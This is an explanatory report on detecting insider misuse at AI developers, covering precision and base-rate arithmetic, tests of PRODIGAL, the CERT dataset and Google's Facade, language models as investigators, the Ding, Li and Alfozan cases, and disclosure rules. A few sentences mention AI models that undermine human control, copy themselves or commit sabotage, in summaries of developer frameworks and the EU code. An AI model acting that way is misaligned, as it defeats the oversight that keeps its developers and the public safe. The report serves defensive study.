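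Another compromise is a cheap second check. If a missed case costs $1 million, the earlier cost rule justifies a $10,000 investigation only when the probability of misuse is above about 1%. A flagged person would meet that threshold at the example company but not at the lowest base rate in the table, where the probability is 0.2%. A discreet $100 look at the logs is worthwhile above 0.01%, so it would be reasonable in both cases. The $100 has to include any harm to the employee, which grows quickly if her colleagues find out.

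An accusation needs far stronger evidence than a flag. The National Research Council advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed follow-up investigation and not be the basis for a personnel decision. It noted that when doctors screen for rare diseases, they use either a much more accurate test or a better follow-up test for people who test positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up, but an AI developer may have one if it keeps the text of employees' requests to its models.

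Suppose the example company gives each flagged person a second check that leaves 80% of misusers and 5% of innocent people under suspicion, and that its errors are independent of the first system's:

1. The system flags 1.6 misusers and 20 innocent people in an average month.
2. The second check leaves 80% of the 1.6 misusers under suspicion, or 1.28.
3. It leaves 5% of the 20 innocent people under suspicion, or 1.
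4. Precision rises to 1.28 ÷ 2.28, or about 56%.

Before the second check, the odds that a flagged person is a misuser are 80 to 999. A second flag multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16, which gives 1,280 to 999. The company then investigates only two or three people a month in depth instead of 22, but the two stages together catch 64% of misusers instead of 80%. And 44% of the people flagged at both stages are innocent, about 12 a year, so being flagged twice still doesn't justify treating someone as guilty.

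Independence is the weak point of this calculation. If the system flags an engineer for sending too many queries and the second check looks at her computing power, heavy use of agents could explain both. The 5% might be right for innocent staff in general but much too low for the innocent people who already have a flag. The table shows how quickly precision falls as that share rises:

| Innocent flagged people still under suspicion after the second check | Number a month | Precision |
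|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent checks) | 1 | 56% |
| 20% | 4 | 24% |
| 50% | 10 | 11% |
| 80% | 16 | 7.4% |

In the last row, the second check clears innocent people and misusers at the same rate, so it adds no information and only discards a fifth of the correct flags. The two checks may also agree about misusers, because the most blatant misuse is easy to see in any log. But even if the second check flagged every misuser the first had flagged, precision in the 50% row would rise only to 14%.

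The second check should therefore use evidence that would still look normal if the first flag had an innocent cause. For the engineer with too many queries, an investigator could read a sample of them or compare them with her written assignment. The two checks can also be correlated because an investigator who knows that the system has flagged an engineer may read ordinary requests as suspicious. The company could mix in files from unflagged people and not tell the investigator which are which, although this means looking at the work of people whom nobody suspects.

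There is little direct evidence on how well two-stage checking works for employees. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods in sequence, but found no serious studies of it. An AI developer could begin to collect its own evidence by recording how often a full investigation clears people whom the second check left under suspicion. If close to 80% of them are cleared, the second check is not useful.

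## How well have these systems detected insiders in tests?

The last example assumed an 80% detection rate, but the most realistic tests were less encouraging. On one real company's logs, software found most of the simulated misuse only when it could flag 5,000 person-days a month. When Google tested its own system, the system caught 3 or 4 of 15 employees who were imitating insider misuse. Tests on simulated companies often give much better results, partly because simulated employees are more predictable than real ones.

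Confirmed cases of insider misuse are scarce, so researchers either add invented misuse to real logs or simulate the whole company. The results of both methods depend on how closely the invented misuse resembles real misuse.

### Invented misuse in a real company's logs

Senator and colleagues built their system, PRODIGAL, for a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. A red team (people who imitate attackers) added the simulated misuse, basing its plots on real cases and choosing employees whose ordinary activity suited each plot. It added 98 person-days across 13 people in September 2012 and another 44 across 6 people in October. The researchers saw the answers only after producing their results. They assumed that all the original activity was innocent, so flagging a real misuser would have counted as a false alarm.

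The paper's main results are an AUROC of 0.979 and a lift of 65 on the 50 most suspicious person-days. Even with scores this high, precision could be only about 5%.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, a day of misuse outranks 97.9% of innocent days. But PRODIGAL scored roughly 130,000 person-days a month, so about 2,700 innocent days would still rank above an average day of misuse. In the run that achieved 0.979, only 2 of the top 50 person-days (a precision of 4%) and 5 of the top 500 (1%) involved misuse.

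Lift is how many times more common misuse is among the flagged cases than in the whole population:

lift = precision ÷ base rate

About 0.08% of the person-days in PRODIGAL's data involved misuse. At that base rate, a lift of 65 means a precision of about 5.2% (65 × 0.08%), or two or three days of misuse among the 50 highest-ranked person-days. Lift measures how much better the software is than picking at random, so how often it is right also depends on the base rate. The same lift would give a precision of 65% if the base rate were 1%, and 0.065% if it were 1 in 100,000.

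A detector with a lower AUROC can be much more useful to investigators. Senator and colleagues built one to find a specific plot, in which a ringleader recruits colleagues to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The detector added up the file activity of each person and their chat contacts, and searched their messages for suspicious phrases. On the September data, its AUROC was 0.806, and 43 of its top 500 person-days involved misuse. The own-history method, which found only 3 in its top 500, had an AUROC of 0.970.

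The specialised detector gained little from a longer list. Its top 5,000 contained only 48 days of misuse, against 72 for the own-history method, and it excluded 33 days altogether because they did not fit its assumptions. The researchers did not know what the red team had planned, so it was also lucky for the detector that the main plot was very similar to the one they had prepared for.

Luck probably also contributed to the best figures, since the team ran 484 experiments on two months of data containing only six instances of the main plot. Senator and colleagues said PRODIGAL was not yet ready for deployment. Their results do support using many measures at once. When they removed the 29 of 83 measures that varied least, the AUROC of their best September method fell from 0.970 to 0.793.

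### Simulated companies with predictable staff

Most companies won't share their logs, so many researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Version 4.2 simulates 502 days of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of whom misuse their access. It contains about 33 million logins, emails, website visits, file operations and uses of removable drives.

The CERT dataset's creators generated ordinary activity by drawing random actions from probability distributions. Google's *Facade* paper argues that real employees behave in more varied and less predictable ways than simulated ones, so a detector that does well on CERT data may raise far more false alarms at a large company.

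The misuse is also easy to recognise. Garchery and Granitzer list the five scripted plots in version 6.2. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, and uploads data to WikiLeaks. Comparing the employee with their own history should reveal the change immediately. In another, an employee uploads documents to Dropbox. A rule that flagged every website a person had not visited before caught this plot at virtually every alert budget. Real employees often visit new websites, so the rule would probably flag most employees at a real company.

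Garchery and Granitzer also tested their neural network on real logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included red-team attacks. The table gives the share of malicious users it found on an average day, averaged over every alert budget up to the limit shown:

| Data | Largest daily alert budget | Malicious users found |
|---|---|---|
| CERT logins (simulated) | 1,000 of about 4,000 people | 93% |
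| Los Alamos logins (real) | 4,000 of about 12,000 people | 65% |

The network did worse on the real logins even though investigators could check a larger share of staff. The attacks were different, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much testing on CERT inflates detectors' scores. The shares of staff to be checked are also very large, since a quarter of the example company would be 500 people a day.

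On the real logins, a simple rule did about as well as the neural network. The rule flagged anyone who logged in from a computer they had not used during the training period. At the largest budget, the rule averaged 89% and the network 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even on CERT data, precision can be very low. In the study by Bertrand and colleagues, which wrongly flagged about 46 person-days per simulated day, one run produced these results:

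| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days with misuse | 863 | 106 |
| Ordinary person-days | 22,960 | 306,526 |

The system flagged 23,823 person-days, of which 863 were misuse, so its precision was 3.6%, although it detected 89% of the 969 days of misuse and had an AUROC of 0.958. (The paper's text says it detected 860 of 966 days, which also gives a precision of 3.6%.) Misuse makes up about 0.3% of these person-days. If it were as rare as in version 6.2, about 1 in 100,000, roughly one flag in 7,800 would be correct at the same error rates. The system compared each person only with their own past, so its results are not evidence for or against peer comparison.

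Many studies summarise their results with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either rate is very low. The results in the table give an F1 of about 0.07. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a comparison in which existing methods averaged 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on Chimera, a newer simulation with more varied attacks. The gap between 0.07 and 0.99 on versions of the same dataset probably reflects how researchers choose and count cases as much as how good their software is. Garchery and Granitzer point out that there is no standard way to run the test. They note that one system with an AUROC of 0.99 used a very limited part of the data and relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit.

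A simulation can also give the detector information that no employer has. The basic version of Kausar and colleagues' system produced 33.7 confirmed false alarms per run, while a version that required more than one kind of evidence produced 0.2. But the detector received signals derived from the simulated employees' explicit goals and plans. A real company would have to infer its employees' intentions from what they do, so it should not expect the same improvement.

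### Checking whether an action fits the person

Google has used Facade since 2018 to look for employees who open things they have no apparent reason to open. Most of the methods described so far ask whether someone did more of something than her colleagues. Facade instead checks whether the people who normally use a document are the kind of people she works with. It works as follows:

1. Facade takes a log entry showing that an employee opened a document, queried a database table or used an internal website. It ignores the content.
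2. It describes the document by the people who have opened it before, giving more weight to those who opened it often.
3. It describes the employee by the people she meets, reviews code with, shares a manager with or shares a budget with, along with her type of job and how long she has worked there.
4. Neural networks convert each description into a list of numbers. During training, they learn to produce similar lists for people and documents that normally go together.
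5. The score is the cosine distance between the two lists, which depends on the angle between them. A large distance means that the action does not fit the person.
6. Facade discards a high-scoring action if enough other people with similar colleagues did something similar.
7. It groups each person's remaining actions from the past week into clusters of similar actions, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds them up.

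The last step prevents repeated actions from dominating the total. An engineer who opens the same unfamiliar folder 500 times gets about the same score as if she had opened it once, but five unrelated, unfamiliar documents count separately. When the Google team summed or averaged the scores instead, it needed orders of magnitude more audits to get similar results.

Google had too few known attacks to train the networks on, so it made artificial examples by mixing up the logs. Suppose Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a payroll table. The training data would include those two real pairs and two false ones, Alice with the payroll table and Bob with the chip design. The networks learned to tell real pairs from false ones using a year of logs, with ten false pairs for each real one.

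Some false pairs are harmless, because Alice and Bob may do the same job. The Google team proved that, under idealised conditions, this does not spoil the ranking. The networks still learn to order actions by this ratio:

ratio = how common the action is among people in her position ÷ how common it is overall

A low ratio is suspicious. If 1% of all actions at the company involve a certain set of chip designs, but 20% of a chip engineer's do, her ratio is 20. If only 0.01% of a lawyer's actions involve them, the lawyer's ratio is 0.01. Rarity alone doesn't make an action suspicious, which should help specialists whose work looks unusual to others.

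To test Facade, 15 Google employees interested in cybersecurity spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers used their ordinary access and took nothing out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 logged actions to the simulated attacks.

Google reports a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single actions. At that rate, Facade finds only the highest-scoring of the 980 actions. Because Facade processes about 10 billion actions a year, it would still produce around 80 false alarms a day. Checking one action in 100,000 would require about 270 checks a day and find four of the 980. Google argues that such a low detection rate is acceptable because finding one action can lead investigators to the rest.

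Ranking people worked better than ranking actions. With ten audits a day in a workforce of more than 100,000, Facade found 3 or 4 of the 15 volunteers (20% to 27%). The audits covered less than 0.01% of the workforce each day, and Google bases its other reported false-positive rate on that share. If all the volunteers were active in the same two weeks, investigators would have made 140 audits, and about 2% to 3% of those would have identified a volunteer. This is far better than chance, because 140 random audits would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the 15.

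A version of Facade trained on logs that ended a year before the attacks did about as well as newer versions at the low false-positive rates that matter. Facade updates its information about each person's colleagues every day, so a change of team doesn't require retraining. At a fast-growing AI developer, a fixed limit on query counts would probably stop being useful sooner.

The test suited Facade because volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, which is what Facade is designed to detect. The Google team says Facade can't detect an employee who misuses files relevant to her own job. At an AI developer, an engineer who copied weights she works with every day could look normal. Facade also leaves out anything that more than 2,000 people use in a day, which could exclude a popular internal model. It doesn't cover AI agents either, because it describes people by their meetings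 and managers, and agents have neither.

Facade's developers worked for Google, and they also designed the test and reported the results. They assumed that an investigator would recognise every attacker she audited, so the detection rate would probably be lower in practice. Google has published code for the model but not its logs, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same data. The team also says Facade uncovered several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use, but gives too little detail to work out a detection rate.

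### Language models as investigators

A language model can read an employee's messages and logs together and explain why they look suspicious. Flynt, an independent researcher, tested ten models on a simulated company. An ordinary program generated the events of 51 days, and language models wrote only the text of messages and other documents, so that two records of the same event couldn't contradict each other. Of the 2,904 records, 106 were part of incidents of misuse or carelessness.

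Each model worked in three stages:

1. It read logs from before any misuse had begun and flagged employees who looked unusual. All of them were innocent, so this gave a baseline false-positive rate.
2. It read the later logs in seven-day windows and passed on anyone with at least two warning signs.
3. It read the full record and chat messages of each person it had passed on, then judged whether they were innocent, suspicious or a likely threat.

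DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both reached an F1 of 0.80 for their final judgements, but DeepSeek's baseline false-positive rate was 0.021 and Llama's was 0.813. In a group of 48 innocent employees, DeepSeek flagged 1 and Llama flagged 39.

The F1 scores match because the models' final suspects were the same three people, two real insiders and one innocent employee. Precision was 2 ÷ 3 and the detection rate was 100%, so F1 was 0.80. F1 doesn't count the people the last stage cleared. With Llama, a model would have read the full records and messages of most of the workforce before clearing them. At the example company, the same rates would flag about 42 innocent people with DeepSeek and about 1,620 with Llama. Flynt concludes that any such comparison should report the baseline false-positive rate along with F1.

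An insider phoned the innocent employee, and 17 minutes later someone logged in to the employee's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still judged the victim to be suspicious or a threat. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him because his normal work had continued that day on his usual devices.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because Flynt scored the models on only two insiders. A system that caught half of all insiders would catch both a quarter of the time. The logs also contained clues that a real company's logs might not have, such as a field linking the suspicious login to the phone call. The scoring excluded a third employee, who had carelessly published a password. The rule requiring two warning signs would have missed him because he produced only one, so Flynt's system used a separate scan for leaked passwords.

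### How much comparing people with colleagues helps

PRODIGAL provides the most direct evidence, because Senator and colleagues ran similar software with different baselines. The table shows how many of October's 44 days of misuse were among the most suspicious person-days. Judging by its label, the peer-group run compared each person's day with the median of one group on the same day.

| Baseline | AUROC | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
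|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own days | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| A peer group on the same day | 0.914 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| None (raw measures) | 0.909 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Comparing people with their peer group worked better than using the raw measures, and comparing them with their own history worked better still. The choice of baseline may not fully explain these differences, because the runs also differed in other settings. For example, the peer-group run used differences from the median, while the own-history run used percentile ranks. And in September, comparing people with the whole workforce had found more misuse near the top of the list than comparing them with their own past. These results are a good reason to test both baselines, but they don't show that either is better in general.

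Another PRODIGAL method compared each person's monthly totals with everyone else's, much as the example company does. In October, its AUROC was 0.981, and the 100 people it ranked as most suspicious included 3 of the 6 misusers. In September, the top 100 included only 2 of 13. Investigating the top 100 each month would have given a precision of 3% in October and 2% in September.

The Google team tested Facade with and without the step that discards an action when people with similar colleagues have done something similar. Both versions used information about colleagues. For requests to internal websites and services, the step reduced the false-positive rate more than twentyfold at the strictest cut-offs. For database tables, it nearly halved the number of checks needed to find an attack. For documents, it made no noticeable difference.

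Comparing people with their colleagues was therefore most useful for explaining activity that looked strange but was routine, such as a team starting to use a new internal tool. The same comparison could hide colleagues who conspire, as in PRODIGAL's main plot, because Google assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one.

Kausar and colleagues also compared people with others in the same role when they tested their system on 252 employees from the CERT data. The system had many other inputs, including file copying, late-night activity and email to outsiders, so an overall score can't show how much the peer comparison contributed. Researchers would have to run the system again without the comparison to measure that.

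None of these tests measured detection from the requests that people send to AI models. PRODIGAL's logs date from 2012, the CERT data simulate ordinary office work, and Facade doesn't use the content of what people open. An AI developer therefore can't use these results to estimate how often it would detect an employee who asks an unreleased model for help with a cyberattack. It could run its own version of Google's exercise, with supervised volunteers sending agreed test requests. The volunteers should include people whose normal job involves sensitive subjects, and someone other than the detector's developers should design the test.

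## What is publicly known about insiders and monitoring at AI developers?

Court records and news reports describe three recent cases of alleged insider misuse at AI developers: Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. A jury convicted Ding, while Li denies wrongdoing and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. All three cases are about taking information, not harmful use of a model or sabotage, so they can't show how well companies detect either of those. They are also a poor guide to the base rate of insider misuse, because they include only people whose employers became suspicious and went to court or the police.

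No public account of the three cases says that peer comparison led to the discovery. But we can use the evidence that came out later to ask what a comparison could have shown, and when.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019, and he worked on technology for its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice, trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. While at Google, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

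In the last days of 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as his company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The uploads at issue in the trial had ended about eight months earlier. After learning about the conference, security staff checked surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China, which made it look in the badge records as if he was at his US office.

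The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026). In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

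Ding might not have stood out if Google had compared only the number of files that each engineer opened. Prosecutors told the jury that he transferred more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026), while the 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000. That is roughly 10 to 20 files a week over the 49 weeks of uploads, and an engineer could easily open that many for work. His lawyers also argued that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him anyway, but wide access would have made his opening them look normal.

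Comparing where engineers sent files would have been more useful. If none of Ding's peers uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, his first upload could have stood out in May 2022, about 19 months before Google learned of his company. The software would have had to distinguish personal accounts from work accounts, because Google's engineers probably send data to Google Cloud all the time. A rule that flagged any confidential file sent to a personal account could have raised the same alert without a peer group.

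Comparing Ding with his own past activity might also have worked at first, since he had been at Google for about three years when the uploads began. But after a few months of steady uploads, a moving average would have risen to include them, and they would have looked normal for him.

Google was already using Facade when Ding uploaded the files, but his case is not a clear failure of Facade. Facade isn't designed to catch people who misuse files relevant to their own job, and Ding worked on the kind of technology that the files described. Whether Facade ever flagged him is not public.

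### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li joined xAI, the company behind the Grok models, in early 2023. He was on a 20-person technical team that trained and developed Grok, according to Business Today (2025). xAI alleges that he copied confidential information and trade secrets from his work laptop to a personal storage device and tried to hide what he had done.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* gives xAI's version of the timeline:

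1. On 25 July 2025, Li sold the last of several million dollars' worth of company stock and copied the files.
2. On 28 July, he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.
3. On 11 August, xAI discovered the copying during a routine review of logs from its security software.

xAI also says that Li admitted to taking documents at a meeting on 14 August, and that it later found more material on his devices.

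In September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself if prosecutors brought a criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging employees to steal. A judge dismissed that suit for good on 15 June 2026, ruling that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether Li took anything. xAI's separate case against him was still open that month, and he continued to deny wrongdoing, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*.

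If xAI's account is right, its logs contained evidence of the copying for 17 days before anyone noticed. A daily comparison of how much data people copied to personal devices would probably have flagged Li on 25 or 26 July, before he resigned. Assuming the team still had about 20 members, it was large enough for a cut-off of three to flag one person with an extreme total. A month-end comparison, like the example company's, would have come three days after he resigned.

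A flag on 25 July would have come after the copying, or at best during it. It could have helped xAI recover the files sooner, perhaps before Li left, but only a block on copying would have kept the files on the laptop. The flag would not have helped if nobody had looked at it until the routine review on 11 August.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked there as an engineering lead. Prosecutors allege that he hid a small recording device behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. OpenAI's security team found the device two days later in a physical search. The company said it then used its own models to learn where the device came from and identify the employee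 who planted it.

Security cameras had also recorded Alfozan near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors say a camera installed after the listening device was found filmed him checking behind the television. They also say OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device.

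The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The judge first kept him in custody because he might flee, but in November ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

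The allegations have changed during the case. A week before the November hearing, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, they said investigators had found trade secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. His lawyer said most, if not all, of the government's concerns would prove unfounded. OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

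Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used a workplace productivity tool to ask where OpenAI's leaders met and to look up meeting rooms and calendars. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, investigators reported that he asked an internal tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company, and exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family. The questions about how to record audio allegedly came from a chatbot account tied to his wife.

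A comparison of work accounts could have covered only part of this:

| Alleged evidence | Source | Visible in a comparison of work accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about leaders' meeting rooms and calendars | Workplace productivity tool | Yes |
| Questions about meetings with Saudi organisations | Internal OpenAI tool | Yes |
| Access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" | Investigators' account | Yes, if the folder was on OpenAI's systems |
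| Questions about recording audio | Chatbot account tied to his wife | No |
| Messages with a member of the Saudi royal family | WhatsApp | No |
| Repeated presence near the conference room | Security cameras | No |
| The recording devices | Physical search and an unattended bag | No |

The visible activity would have been weak evidence at the time. Office staff look up rooms and calendars every day, so the number of questions would probably not have stood out. The software would have needed to detect that Alfozan was asking about rooms that only executives and their assistants could book. Even then, he might have been arranging a meeting for an executive, and someone working on a deal with a Saudi company would have good reason to ask about meetings with it. A flag could have prevented the recording only if he had asked these questions well before 28 September and an investigator had acted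 on the flag.

The questions about recording were much more revealing, but comparing employees' work accounts could not have found them. Prosecutors have not named the chatbot, but even if OpenAI ran it, the account tied to his wife would not have been in any employee peer group. Comparing downloads would not have revealed the recording either, because what people said in the conference room was not in any activity log.

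### What the developers say they do

AI developers acknowledge insider risk in their safety documents but say little about how they look for it. Anthropic is unusually direct about what its defences don't cover. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is a set of protections for models that could be especially dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic says the standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders and that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a state intelligence service.

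This statement is useful because outsiders can learn from it that ASL-3 does not guarantee protection against model theft by every employee. It doesn't include details of how Anthropic monitors the insiders the standard does cover, or whether the company compares them with their colleagues.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, calls for safeguards that hold up against malicious actors inside or outside the company. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said its security programme protected against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". It offered the case as an example of AI helping with security. The AI helped only after a person had found the device, so the case is evidence that models can help trace a suspect, but it does not show whether they can pick one out of a workforce. OpenAI also monitors its staff's use of Codex,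 its coding agent, to detect misbehaviour by the model rather than by the employee.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar emphasis. The passage that Delaney and colleagues cite describes protections for cases where a model used internally might undermine human control. An employee who deliberately uses a model to cause harm is a different problem, because the model may be doing what its user wants. Google has published much more about monitoring people, in its work on Facade.

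These statements describe aims, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a company would notice a biosecurity tester whose questions went beyond her assignment, or how many other testers it would question in the process.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND, a US research organisation, has published a more specific standard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the attackers that a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and level 5 covers the operations those organisations treat as top priorities.

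RAND's level 3 is therefore the lowest at which a company could claim to stop an insider. Stopping an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service would probably require a higher level, because the service can supply money, tools and expertise that the employee lacks. RAND's level 3, which includes insiders as a category, is a separate standard from Anthropic's ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders.

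RAND recommends that companies set up a programme for dealing with insider threats and also reduce what an insider can do. It advises them to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, limit how many people can access the weights, and have outside experts test the defences.

Limiting access also shrinks the peer group. If a company cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 50 to 6, the group would be too small for a reliable peer comparison. The company should still limit access, because 44 fewer people could steal the weights and checking every copy would become practical.

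These levels concern theft of the weights, so reaching level 3 would not show that a company can detect harmful use. An engineer can get dangerous advice from an unreleased model without copying its weights.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have introduced rules that touch on internal use of AI models, but none of those rules sets a standard for detecting insider misuse.

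California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with redactions where necessary. The framework must describe how they assess and manage such risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also consider whether their protections are adequate when deciding to use a model extensively internally. They must report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

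One provision of SB 53 addresses insiders more directly by requiring developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. A company could meet this requirement by describing its access controls, without mentioning whether it compares employees with their peers. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law requires companies to describe their practices and follow the plan they describe, but sets no minimum standard for the plan.

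New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text on these points as substantially identical to California's, so it leaves developers much the same freedom.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models must protect against insider threats, which in the code include a model that copies itself or commits sabotage. They must also describe to the European AI Office how each model has been used, how they expect people to use it, and all the security measures they have put in place. A signatory that uses anomaly detection to protect its models would presumably have to include that in the description. Employees and outside researchers might never see the description, because it goes to the AI Office.

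The code applies only to its signatories. Other developers must still show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce serious risks from the development and use of the most powerful models. The act does not state explicitly whether this includes risks from use inside the company.

SB 53 and the EU code also require companies to report serious incidents within one to 15 days, depending on the rule and the danger. These reports cover only incidents the company knows about, so regulators can't learn from them how many cases the company missed or how many innocent people it investigated.

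### A proposal to report on monitoring

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a guide by Delaney and colleagues on what companies should tell regulators about internal use. The guide groups evidence by whether an insider has the means to cause serious harm, the motive to do so, and the opportunity to do it undetected. It treats anomaly detection as evidence about opportunity, because good monitoring makes it harder to act unnoticed. It treats the number of people the company flags as evidence about motive.

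Several of the items would help a regulator judge a system of outlier flags, although each leaves something important out:

| What the company would report | What a regulator could learn | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it logs all interactions with internal models and applies anomaly detection to them | Whether it checks the logs automatically | Whether the checks work |
| How many people it flagged | How much suspicion the system creates | How many of them were innocent |
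| How many people have each type of access, including to helpful-only models | Whether the natural peer groups are large enough | Which people it compares with one another |
| Results of security tests that imitate insiders | Whether the defences stop or notice a simulated insider | How often they flag innocent staff |
| Security violations and breaches | How much misuse it knows about | How much it has missed |

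The flag count is the hardest of these to interpret, because the company's settings can determine it almost entirely. Delaney and colleagues say that a low number of flagged people, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, would be evidence that internal use is safe. But if nobody on a small team can reach the cut-off, the count would be zero even if six people were stealing files. A quota of 12 flags a day would produce 720 flags in a quarter of 60 working days, even if everyone were honest.

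A company that expects a high count to alarm regulators could also raise its cut-off so that it flags fewer people. A regulator could discourage this by asking for the cut-off and the results of investigations along with the count.

Suppose the example company reported about 65 flags in a quarter, as a detection rate of 80% and a monthly false-positive rate of 1% would produce. From that figure alone, the regulator couldn't tell whether 65 employees were dishonest or none were. If the company also reported that investigators had confirmed misuse in 5 cases and cleared the rest, the regulator could estimate precision at about 8%. Estimating the detection rate would still require something like Google's exercise with volunteers, because the company can't count the misusers it never found.

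Delaney and colleagues want the material on insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the reporting on misbehaviour by AI systems. They argue that a detailed description of vetting, access rules and monitoring could guide a malicious insider, and note that companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason. The flag counts would also have to comply with employment and privacy law.

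They argue that companies should report because outsiders know very little about how companies use their most capable models internally. They accept that even excellent vetting can't eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents, but think this makes honest reporting about the defences more valuable. They also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and to explain why any type of evidence is missing. Otherwise, a regulator couldn't tell whether a company left out a figure because it was uninformative or because the company had never collected it.

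Companies have more reason to keep their detection thresholds secret than the number of people they flag. An insider who knew the exact cut-off for downloads could try to stay below it, but knowing that the company flagged 65 people last quarter and cleared 60 would help her much less. Companies could probably publish totals like these without weakening their defences, as long as the groups were large enough that colleagues couldn't work out who was involved. In a team of six, even reporting that one person was flagged might reveal who it was.

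The proposal also covers only harm that people cause through access to internal models, which is narrower than its discussion of insiders might suggest. Hiding a recorder in a conference room or stealing chip designs would largely fall outside it. Reports that followed the guide closely could therefore miss the kind of conduct that prosecutors described in the Ding and Alfozan cases. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would also be of limited value unless regulators could assess them.

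### What remains unpublished

AI developers have not published the information needed to tell whether comparing employees with their peers works, including the thresholds they use, the sizes of their peer groups, how many people they flag and what investigators find. It also isn't clear which developers make these comparisons when they monitor internal models.

Google has disclosed the most, publishing the design and test results of Facade, its system for detecting insider threats. But it has not published how many employees Facade flags in normal use or how many of those employees investigators clear, so outsiders can't calculate how likely a flagged employee is to have done anything wrong.

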